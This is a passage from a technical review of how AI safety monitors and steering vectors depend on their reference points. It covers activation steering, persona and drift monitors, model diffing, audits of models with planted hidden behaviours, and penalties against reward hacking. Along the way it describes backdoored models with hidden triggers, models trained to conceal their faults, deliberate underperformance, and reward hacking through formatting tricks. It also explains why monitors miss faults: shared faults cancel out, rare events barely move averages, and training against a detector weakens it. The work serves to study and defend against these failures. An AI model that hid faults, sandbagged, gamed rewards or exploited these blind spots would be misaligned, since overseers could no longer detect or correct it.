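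Nobody is sure why the offset exists. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a forum post by ojorgensen (2023), speculates that it keeps a slightly loving text distinct from a very loving one. Networks of this type repeatedly rescale activations to a standard length, which would move both texts to the same point if there were no offset.

Jorgensen and colleagues showed the effect of the offset in GPT-2 XL by listing the words most closely associated with the average activation for three genres of story. Without centring, the top five words were identical for fantasy, science fiction and sport, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the lists included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "cheering" for sport.

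They then tested centred vectors on three tasks:

- GPT-2 Small completed toxic comments from their first halves. A centred vector built from loving texts produced less toxic and more positive completions than any other method they tried, including the same vector without centring. A centred vector built from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive.
- The same model continued stories for 80 tokens while the researchers steered it towards another genre. Words typical of the new genre became more common and those typical of the old one became rarer. In an example with the larger Llama-2 7B, a boy who was kicking a football came inside to report a strange creature in the garden, which turned out to be a fairy.
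- GPT-J-6B received vectors meant to trigger simple functions, such as answering "England" with "London". At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy over six functions from 29.2 to 45.7 percent. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

Centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J-6B, and the size of the offset did not seem to predict which layers would benefit. All these models are small and old by 2026 standards. The results are good evidence that the offset interferes with steering, but the researchers did not examine which other features the subtraction removes.

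### Traits that cancel

Mean-centring subtracts the reference average to remove the offset, but this also subtracts the average level of every trait in the reference texts.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, the first for friendliness and the second for dishonesty. (In a real network, each trait is spread over many numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.) Developers want a friendlier model, and their friendly target texts have a mean activation of (12, 4). If the reference texts have a mean of (10, 4), the steering vector is

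$$(12, 4) - (10, 4) = (2, 0)$$

The vector's dishonesty component is zero because both datasets contain dishonesty at level 4. If the reference texts had been honest, with a mean of (10, 0), the vector would have been (2, 4).

For steering, the vector (2, 0) is better because it makes the model friendlier without changing its honesty, whereas (2, 4) would also make the model more dishonest. But (2, 0) can mislead developers who use it to find out what the target texts contain or to monitor the model. They might conclude that the friendly texts have no problem with honesty, when those texts are just as dishonest as the reference texts.

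Researchers sometimes cancel a shared feature on purpose. In ojorgensen's post, the average activation for sports stories is the sum of a sports feature, a story feature and the offset. Subtracting the average for stories of all genres should therefore leave only the sports feature:

$$(\text{sports} + \text{stories} + b) - (\text{stories} + b) = \text{sports}$$

In GPT-2 XL, subtracting only the offset gave a vector associated with words such as "swirling" and "clenched", which suit an action scene. Subtracting the average for all stories gave a vector whose top words included "spectators" and "scoreboard". This evidence is anecdotal, as the post acknowledges, but it suggests that subtraction can remove a shared feature from a vector in a real network. The claim that it would remove a harmful trait in the same way is inferred from the algebra, and neither the post nor Jorgensen and colleagues'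 experiments tested it.

### The zero of the score

Besides determining the vector, a reference can set the point from which developers measure along it. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, make this explicit by splitting an activation into three parts:

$$h = h_0 + u + p\,v$$

Here $h_0$ is the reference activation, $u$ is the part of the difference $h - h_0$ that is perpendicular to the vector, and $p$ is the position along it:

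$$p = \frac{v \cdot (h - h_0)}{\|v\|^2} = \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|^2} - \frac{v \cdot h_0}{\|v\|^2}$$

The last term is a constant, so $p$ is an affine function of the activation (a linear function plus a constant). The score is zero at $h_0$, but generally not when every entry of the activation is zero. Marshall and colleagues argue that a zero activation is a poor default because typical activations are far from it and most behaviours have a typical level other than "none".

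The table gives scores for two activations from the friendliness example. The first, (12, 4), is the target mean. The second, (12, 40), is equally friendly but ten times as dishonest.

| Steering vector | Reference | Score of (12, 4) | Score of (12, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (10, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | (10, 0) | 1 | 8.2 |
| (0, 1), dishonesty alone | (10, 4) | 0 | 36 |
| (0, 1), dishonesty alone | (10, 0) | 4 | 40 |

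With the vector (2, 0), no amount of dishonesty changes the score, and changing the reference point would not help. The last two rows use a vector that does measure dishonesty, and the dishonest reference lowers both scores by 4. An alarm set at 3 would miss the ordinary level of dishonesty but easily catch the extreme one.

For many purposes the zero makes no difference. If developers compare two activations along the same vector, the constant cancels:

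$$p(h_1) - p(h_2) = \frac{v \cdot (h_1 - h_2)}{\|v\|^2}$$

Rankings, correlations and changes over time are therefore the same for any fixed reference. The same is true of an alarm threshold that developers set relative to other scores, such as the lowest quarter, as long as they compute all the scores the same way.

Centring is also redundant when developers build the vector by subtracting one activation from another, because $(x - b) - (y - b) = x - y$. For example, one early steering vector was the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". The subtraction removes the offset, but it also makes the second activation the reference, so any trait the two activations share still disappears.

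### Rare and mixed behaviour

Even with a clean reference, a harmful trait may barely affect the average. Suppose a trait of size 50 appears in one target text in 1,000 and in none of the reference texts. It adds only 0.05 to the target mean. If the texts also differ by 2 in friendliness, the steering vector is (2, 0.05), which is within 1.5 degrees of pure friendliness. A text with the full trait would score about 1.6 along this vector, compared with 1.0 for an equally friendly text without it, but a friendlier text without the trait could also score 1.6.

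A small dataset may not contain the trait at all. If the trait appears in about one in 1,000 target texts, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of including no example of it.

Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, give the general formula. If the target texts fall into several groups, where group $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ and a mean activation $\mu_k$, then

$$\bar h_{\text{target}} - \bar h_{\text{ref}} = \sum_k \pi_k \, (\mu_k - \bar h_{\text{ref}})$$

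Each group contributes in proportion to its share, so unrelated groups dilute the signal from the relevant one. Guérand and Nguyen derive this from the formula and do not measure the dilution separately. To address it, they find clusters of target activations that have no counterpart in the reference data and build the steering vector from those. This method changed behaviour in several models, but they do not expect it to outperform simpler methods that others have already tuned.

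The average difference from the reference can also be zero because groups cancel each other. If a chatbot flatters half its users and belittles the other half, then on a scale from hostile to flattering, half its activations might lie 4 above the reference and half 4 below, which average to zero. Pham and colleagues study sets of activations that have the same mean but different spreads. They pass each activation through many random nonlinear functions before averaging. These functions combine a number with its absolute value. In the chatbot example, the average absolute value is 4, compared with zero for a chatbot that always stays at the reference. They prove that, in a simplified model of activations, a large enough difference in total spread remains detectable after this process.

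### How developers build steering vectors now

Many researchers now build vectors for character traits with the "persona vectors" method, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, as Lambert explains in the RLHF textbook. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and to hallucination. The model answers the same prompts under two sets of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other asking it only to be helpful. A judge scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that are incoherent or don't match their instructions. They then average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers in each group, and the difference between the two averages is the vector.

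This method uses the model's own ordinary behaviour as its reference. By the algebra above, a bad habit that the model shows under both instructions will cancel out. For example, a hallucination vector built from a model that always flatters its users would contain little or no flattery.

Some newer methods choose a direction for each input instead of adding the same vector every time. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the input resembles the texts used to derive the direction, and weakens the steering or switches it off if it doesn't. The paper adds this check because several earlier methods made models more truthful on one benchmark but much worse at general knowledge and mathematics. This protects those abilities, but it would also leave a harmful behaviour untouched if that behaviour appeared only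 on inputs that fail the check.

Results still depend heavily on the examples used to build the vectors. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) used the same difference-in-means formula to build vectors from seven datasets. These vectors scored between 0.730 and 0.990 out of 1 for how reliably they could change one model's behaviour.

### The Assistant Axis

Developers can also use a direction just to monitor a model, by recording where the model's activations fall along that direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for the helpful character that chatbots play by default. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant, and then answer the same questions in their default character. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default character minus the average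 for the roles that the models fully adopted. A low score along this axis means the model has drifted from its default character.

In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. To see whether drift leads to harm, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role, recorded its score, and then asked a harmful question. The correlation between the score and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so the score accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, how often they gave harmful answers depended heavily on the role. For example, "angel" and "demon" were at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

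For the angel and demon roles, the measured distance from the reference did not reflect harm. Both scores showed that the model had left its usual character, so neither role was hidden.

A fault in the default character would be harder to detect. If the usual Assistant has a flattery level of 5 and the roles average 2, the axis includes 3 units of flattery, and a model that flatters more scores as more like the Assistant. If the roles also averaged 5, the subtraction would remove flattery from the axis. This is also an inference from the algebra, although Lu and colleagues warn that the Assistant character could carry unwanted associations.

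They also use the axis to change behaviour. Whenever an activation's score falls below a threshold τ, they raise it to τ:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \,\min(v \cdot h - \tau, \; 0)$$

The method cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of ability, when τ was set at the 25th percentile of a large sample of scores. That percentile is close to the Assistant's average score. The method has no effect on harmful behaviour that scores above τ.

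Both the axis and the threshold came from English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B, one of the three models. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, an angle of about 68 degrees. Two separate English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gap. (A language model translated the prompts, and no person checked them.)

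In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state fell below the English threshold, and the shortfall was generally larger for languages with less text on the web. An alarm set at that threshold would flag normal behaviour in Swahili as drift. Developers could avoid these false alarms by lowering the threshold for every language, but that would let English conversations drift further before anyone noticed.

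### Monitoring a model as it trains

Another possible reference is the model's own state before training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use it to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They first find directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations. The drift along trait $t$ after $k$ steps is

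$$\Delta_t^{(k)} = v_t \cdot \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)$$

where $v_t$ has length 1. A statistical model turns the seven drifts into a predicted rate of misaligned answers and raises an alarm above 6 percent.

On datasets not used to set it up, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 percent) and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones (2.0 percent). Its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of directions. With seven directions for traits such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9 percent of the dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9 percent. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7 percent but raised false alarms on 25.5 percent of the safe checkpoints.

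The size of the drift did not reliably indicate how dangerous a model was. In one comparison, the researchers trained models on the same prompts about extreme sports, with either reckless or careful answers. Llama 3.1 8B moved 72 percent as far when trained on the careful answers as when trained on the reckless ones. Yet the model trained on reckless answers gave misaligned answers 22.2 percent of the time, while the one trained on careful answers gave none.

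When the model was already misaligned before the monitored training began, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in nine test runs. Lowering the alarm threshold to 5 percent made no difference. Recalibrating the monitor helped only partly. With alarms and labels both set at a misalignment rate of 22 percent, it missed 21 percent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 10 percent of safe ones. At thresholds of 15 percent and below, it flagged every checkpoint.

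The formula would predict this failure if $\bar h^{(0)}$ came from the misaligned model, because a model that starts at a harmful position and stays there has zero drift. But the monitor was also trained only on models with a clean start, which alone could explain the failure. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor completely failed to detect existing misalignment, but not that the subtraction caused the failure.

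Another measured failure comes from *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a model trained to adopt an evil persona when a trigger appears in the prompt. The model's activations along the evil direction stayed near the baseline without the trigger, but rose sharply when it was present, and the model behaved badly. The vector worked correctly in both cases, but monitoring only prompts without the trigger would not have revealed the persona. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 115 prompts has an 89 percent chance of missing it. Nghiem and colleagues leave deliberately hidden behaviour of this kind to future work.

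Screening training data before use has had mixed results. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measured two sets of training texts along eight persona directions. Both sets taught a model the same seven false facts, but the texts in one set came from a model instructed to assert each falsehood without qualification. The directions had perfectly separated examples of each trait in earlier tests, but only sycophancy distinguished the two sets on every fact. The researchers suspect that the difference in sycophancy reflected the compliant tone of the instructed texts more than any misalignment those texts would cause.

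*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviewed monitoring methods, including persona vectors and Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, and found no reported null test for any of them. A null test measures how much a score varies when the model's behaviour has not changed. Developers need to know this before they can call a small score reassuring.

### Monitors that go out of date

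A direction also loses accuracy when developers update the model and keep the old monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple monitors to recognise inputs such as harmful requests or personal information, then tested them unchanged on updated versions of two models. Duan scored each monitor by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, fewer than 4 percent of cases had a large drop. After fine-tuning, between 43 and 54 percent did, depending on the method, and monitors for personal information were affected most.

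When Duan retrained monitors on the updated models, they typically recovered 98 percent of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the relevant direction without erasing it. Duan also restored performance with less effort by running the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the original monitor to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

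These monitors classify the text a model receives. The repair could be riskier for a monitor that measures the model's own character. If fine-tuning had made the model more dishonest on every prompt, mapping its activations to match the old ones could remove that change before the monitor measured it. Duan did not test this case.

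## What the failures share and how each kind could be detected

All six cases share the risk in Duan's repair: a step that makes behaviour easy to compare with a reference also takes some of the harm out of the comparison. There are four main causes:

- The reference already contains the danger, so the danger cancels out.
- The reference moves with the system, so earlier changes stop counting.
- The score is an average, which a rare event barely affects.
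- The method makes the comparison in the wrong place, for example on actions when the harm lies in the states they lead to.

The table sorts the cases by how each method calculates its score. Most have a second cause.

| Case | Main cause | Second cause | Can the system influence its reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, rare extreme outcome | Averaging | – | No |
| KL penalty, reference imitates a trusted person | Danger in the reference | Averaging, if developers look at the figure per token | Yes, through what it has already written |
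| KL penalty on actions, harm in the states reached | Wrong place | Averaging over steps | No, but it chooses the states where the comparison happens |
| Impact penalty, inaction baseline | Danger in the reference | Wrong place, as when a penalty weighs waste and ignores toxicity | No, but it can return the world to the reference |
| Stepwise baseline or reference resets | Moving reference | Danger in the reference, once the reference has absorbed it | Yes |
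| Steering from an average activation | Danger in the reference | Averaging | Only if developers recompute the average from the changed model |

The methods differ most in the last column. Designers need to check a fixed reference only once. If the system can change its reference, a low score can mean either that the behaviour stayed close to the reference or that the reference moved towards the behaviour.

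Whether the system also gains by moving its reference depends on what the training objective includes. Developers treat the reference policy as fixed between resets, so training doesn't reward the policy for shaping the next reference, which drifts as a by-product. But when an agent plans a whole episode under a stepwise baseline, its objective includes the penalties for all later steps, so it gains from an early action that reduces them, such as building a subagent. The silent teacher had the same incentive, because the penalty for each blank line depended on the blank lines before it.

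### Auditing the reference directly

If the danger may already be in the reference, designers need to test the reference on its own, without comparing it with anything. For a KL penalty, they can give the reference policy realistic tasks and count the harmful outcomes. For an inaction baseline, they can simulate the world without the agent and check whether the car crashes or the patient records are lost. For an average activation, they can read the texts it was computed from. Someone then has to decide which outcomes are harmful, which the reference was supposed to make unnecessary. But they have to do this for only one policy, world or dataset, and they can do it before training starts.

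Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how well such audits work. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a milder or a stronger method. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

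The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most useful tools had a helper model write many varied inputs. Success rose to 51.6 percent when these inputs supplied the first words of the tested model's answer, 53.2 percent when they made the tested model write the user's next message, and 58.0 percent when they made it continue plain text outside any chat. Tools that read or altered activations did worse. A steering vector meant to make models more honest cut success to 22.3 percent. Steered models' answers often contained false confessions, which led the agent to investigate faults the models didn't have.

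The training method mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3 percent for models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, and 22.2 percent for models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

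The chat tools use no reference, so an auditor could also apply them to a reference model. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that the original Llama model had quirks of its own, which the agent may have reported. Their scoring would count such a report as a wrong guess, but someone auditing a reference would want to know about those quirks.

Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in one 2025 exercise, three of four teams found an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. In another exercise, reported in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), auditors correctly classified only one of five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests.

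Activation monitors can also take their zero point from something other than the behaviour under investigation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 monitor for models with a planted backdoor, which makes them behave badly only when a trigger appears. To build the monitor, researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous and subtracted its average activation for "no" from its average for "yes". These prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the resulting direction ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time. This result measures how well the monitor separates two kinds of input, and a model that behaved dangerously on every input would provide only one kind.

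### The size of the gradient

Developers can also watch for reward hacking during training without comparing the policy with a reference. The gradient gives the direction in which training changes a model's weights, and its size reflects how steeply the expected reward rises in that direction. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school maths problems. A larger Qwen model, which was given the correct answer, judged each response on a scale from 1 to 5.

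Without any penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to inflate its scores with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The gradient grew as this began. Ackermann and colleagues then tried replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the gradient's size. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

| Training | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 1.5 billion parameters |
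|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger model lost nearly all its ability, so an early warning would have been valuable, but the gradient has weaknesses as an alarm. In the researchers' experiments with reference resets, it also jumped at the start of each round, when training was going well, so a simple threshold could raise many false alarms. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could also miss real hacking, since it stays small if the policy exploits a broad, flat error in the reward model. And because the gradient averages over many responses, a harmful response that appears once in a thousand would probably have little effect on its size.

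### Keeping the first reference

When the reference moves, developers should record the policy's divergence from the first reference as well as from the latest one. In the earlier example of six rounds with resets, the divergences from each round's reference added up to 0.69 nats, but the policy ended 6.2 nats from the first reference.

A total distance from the original policy far above the sum of the rounds' own divergences suggests that each round has been pushing the policy the same way. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, every round did so, and five rounds of 0.5 nats left the policy 12.5 nats from the original. Had the five shifts been in perpendicular directions, it would have ended only 2.5 nats away, which is the sum of the rounds' divergences. A consistent push could be steady progress on the task or a steadily growing fault, so a large gap is a reason to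 look at the responses.

Impact penalties allow a similar check. Designers can penalize the agent using the stepwise baseline and separately log how far the world has diverged from one in which the agent never acted. Because the log doesn't affect the agent's reward, it gives the agent no reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The log would still show the patient records disappearing every night after the agent had set up its script and stopped acting. Over a long period, it would also fill up with legitimate changes that someone would have to sort through.

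Researchers who study a model's internals face the same choice. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a dictionary of simpler features. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to follow these features through training. One keeps a dictionary built from the original model, which gives a stable baseline but may have no entry for a feature that appears later. The other trains each checkpoint's dictionary starting from the previous one, so that features stay matched as they change. With the second method, a feature's meaning could shift a little at each checkpoint without any single comparison showing much change, although this is an inference from how the method works.

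### Looking for rare events

An average should be reported with other figures. For a KL penalty, it is useful to report the total for each episode, which Cohen and colleagues recommend over the figure per token, and the largest log ratios with the responses that produced them. Many of those responses will be harmless, such as one containing an unusual name, so a person or another model has to read them.

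Developers should also report the number of samples, because it limits what these figures can show. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one event that occurs with probability $p$, they need about $3/p$ samples. That is about 3,000 samples for an event that happens once in a thousand tasks, and about 3 million for one that happens once in a million, which is a hundred times as many as Kwa and colleagues' largest sample.

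Developers can reduce this number by exaggerating the change. Kocher and colleagues describe a method that Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath introduced in 2025, which compares two models' logits, the scores from which each model calculates its token probabilities. It adds a multiple α of the difference to the new model's logits and then generates text. For a single choice, this gives

$$\pi_{\text{amp}}(y) \propto \pi(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

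In the hospital example, training raised the deletion rate from one in a million to one in a thousand. With α at 1, the exaggerated policy gives deletion a weight of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, and everything else a weight of about 0.998. It therefore deletes the records in about half its tasks, so a handful of samples would reveal the problem.

The method has two limits. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent, and Kocher and colleagues point out that some behaviours may appear only beyond that point. The method also depends on the ratio between the two policies. If the reference policy deletes records as often as the other policy, the ratio is 1 and the method doesn't exaggerate the deletions, however large α is.

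### Repeating the comparison elsewhere

Designers can check whether a method compares the wrong thing by repeating the comparison on something closer to the harm. For the delivery van, they could compare how often each policy drives on icy roads or how often it crashes. Laidlaw and colleagues' discriminator can estimate the difference when nobody can list every state, though it is least reliable for rare states.

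The choice of text matters in the same way for language models. Kocher and colleagues' own method, Diff Mining, runs a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) and its original on the same texts. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, it finds the 100 tokens whose logits have risen most, then counts which tokens appear most often across all these lists.

They tried it on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. On ordinary web text, the top tokens included "chocolate" and pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. On Spanish and multilingual texts, they also included colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. Maths problems revealed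 a belief about expressing probabilities as odds. The models were the same each time, so developers who had used only the web text would have missed the beliefs about Spanish answers and odds.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) reports a similar limit. Its method compares models on general text and can detect side effects of fine-tuning, but it is less suited to detecting side effects on rare abilities, which may require extra examples.

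Another option is to compare responses by the qualities that people care about. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to compress each response into a list of numbers $z$ that keeps mainly what predicts human preference. They then measured how unusual a response was compared with those of the model before reinforcement learning:

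$$D^2 = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average for the earlier model's responses, and Σ describes how much those responses vary in each direction. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model had unusually large distances. GPT-4 labelled which responses were exploitation, so the result depends partly on its labels.

The researchers flag a response if a normal distribution would produce a distance that large less than 1 percent of the time, and they use the share of flagged responses to measure how severe the problem is. But the reference still affects the result because the calculation divides by Σ. If flattery in the earlier model's responses has a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 3 adds 9 to $D^2$. If the standard deviation is 3, the same rise adds only 1. A later increase in flattery would therefore look ordinary if the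 earlier model sometimes flattered heavily.

### What attribution methods showed about references

Researchers who explain the decisions of neural networks met the problem of references years earlier. An attribution method gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied one called integrated gradients, which compares the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$. The score for part $i$ is

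$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the network's output. The integral averages the effect of a small change in part $i$ along a straight path from the reference to the input. If $x_i$ equals $x'_i$, the score is zero, whatever the network does with that part.

Their example is a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. The reference is often an input of all zeros, in which case the method would give no importance to a blood sugar of zero, even though a patient with that level would be in mortal danger. Suppose predicted risk falls in a straight line from 1 at a blood sugar of 0 to 0 at a normal level of 5. With a reference of 5, the score for a blood sugar of zero is (0 − 5) × (−0.2) = 1, so blood sugar explains all the risk, whereas with a reference of 0 it explains none.

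Images have the same problem. If the reference is a black image, black pixels get no credit even when they make up the object. Sturmfels and colleagues tried other references, including a blurred copy of the image, random noise and the image most different from the original. They also averaged the scores over many references drawn from the training data. Averaging removes dependence on any single colour, but a feature with the same value in the input and in every reference would still score zero.

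They then tested the references by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how much the network's output fell. References drawn from the training data or random noise did well on some versions of the test, but on another version, all the references did about equally well. The researchers did not name a best reference because nobody knows which pixels a network relies on in ordinary images.

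In one experiment, researchers used images of handwritten digits in which they had planted a corner patch whose brightness gave away the answer. Removing the patch confirmed that the network relied on it. Scores averaged over training images highlighted the patch. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, outlined the digit instead, and its picture looked more convincing because it matched what people would expect. Because the researchers had planted the patch, they could tell that the scores were right.

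### Planting a known change

Designers can test a deviation score in the same way, by planting a fault and checking whether the score moves. The fault should go into the system alone, the reference alone, and both. If the hospital agent before training counts as clean and the same agent after training as faulty, the KL divergences are:

| | Clean reference | Faulty reference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean system | 0 | 0.0010 |
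| Faulty system | 0.0059 | 0 |

The zero in the bottom right shows that the score can't detect a fault that the reference shares. The 0.0059 shows that it responds to a fault in the system alone, but the harmless change of phrasing from the same example scores 0.51. A designer who ran this test before training would learn that no useful alarm threshold could catch the deletions.

The largest tests of this kind have used model diffing, which compares the internals of a fine-tuned model with those of the original. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with planted changes, including false facts, harmful advice, a love of cats and a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations on the first five tokens. They then gave an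 AI agent words associated with this difference and text the fine-tuned model wrote when steered in that direction.

The agent could also ask both models five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models and most of the details for 30 percent. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39 percent and 1 percent, respectively, even with 50 questions. The activation differences were therefore very informative, although they came from text unrelated to the planted change.

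Minder and colleagues caution that these models were unusually easy to interpret. Every training example concerned the same narrow topic, and the models seem to have overfitted to it. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's average grade rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces. Diff Mining worked better on mixed data, even with twice as much ordinary text as planted text, perhaps because it can detect small changes among unlikely tokens, not only a strong average shift.

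*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding features that affected the planted behaviour in all ten models it examined. This is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 percent, since a method with that rate would succeed on all ten models about 5 percent of the time.

The paper also includes a null test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* had found that other monitoring methods lacked one. On a scale where 0.5 means a feature is equally strong in both models, every feature the method had not designated as shared scored between 0.492 and 0.506.

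### Swapping the reference

Changing the reference should show whether a verdict depends on it. Minder and colleagues tried this with five planted facts in two models. They compared each altered model with the chat model it came from and with that model's version from before chat training. The agent's grades were about the same with both references, which suggests that the planted facts were easy to find despite all the other changes from chat training. But neither reference contained the planted facts, so the swap could not have shown what happens when the reference has the same fault as the model being tested.

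A more informative swap uses a reference with a different history. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in both Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed whether the models censored sensitive topics and supported the Chinese government's position. Comparing these two models with each other, which the study did not do, would have cancelled out any part of the trait that was equally strong in both.

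The same work found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. A swap can therefore show that two models differ, but not which one, if either, is neutral.

Comparing unrelated models is harder because their activations have no common scale. A crosscoder is a network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. The usual design favours shared features, since each one helps reconstruct both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this version found more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. They consider the extra false positives acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily. On the real models, the usual design found only one general, less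 exclusive version of the political feature.

The tool can also create apparent differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes crosscoders in which features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. A simulation reproduced this gap with 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 concepts, but not with 4,096 entries for 450. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, which these methods can't distinguish from a new feature. They also warn that a feature's apparent absence from the original model doesn't prove that the model lacked it. A developer who finds a bad feature only in the new model may therefore be wrong to conclude that the feature is new and that the original was clean.

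### What these tests can miss

A test that uses planted faults covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, applied two methods to a Qwen model trained to give harmful advice, and both found the problem. When they applied the methods to a Gemma model trained to assume its user was a woman, both missed the assumption, a failure that testing only the Qwen model would not have revealed. The methods instead reported shorter answers and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the training.

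Researchers also often know which prompts bring out the bad behaviour, an advantage that real auditors lack. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) started its comparison from such prompts and calls this an unfair advantage, so the researchers repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The features most relevant to misalignment ranked about as high as before. Using that data helps when the fault came from a known dataset, but not when it was already in the original model.

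A detector provides much weaker independent evidence once developers train against it. Miao and colleagues use their distance both to detect reward hacking and as a penalty during training. After training with the penalty, a low distance could mean that the policy has stopped exploiting the reward model, or that it now does so in ways the distance doesn't detect. The same ambiguity arises when Ackermann and colleagues penalise the gradient's size. In both cases other measures of quality improved too, which suggests that the penalties did more than lower the quantity being penalised. Ackermann and colleagues still advise developers to monitor other kinds of reward hacking separately. The models in *AuditBench* illustrate a related risk, because training them not to confess made direct questions much less useful while the planted behaviour remained.

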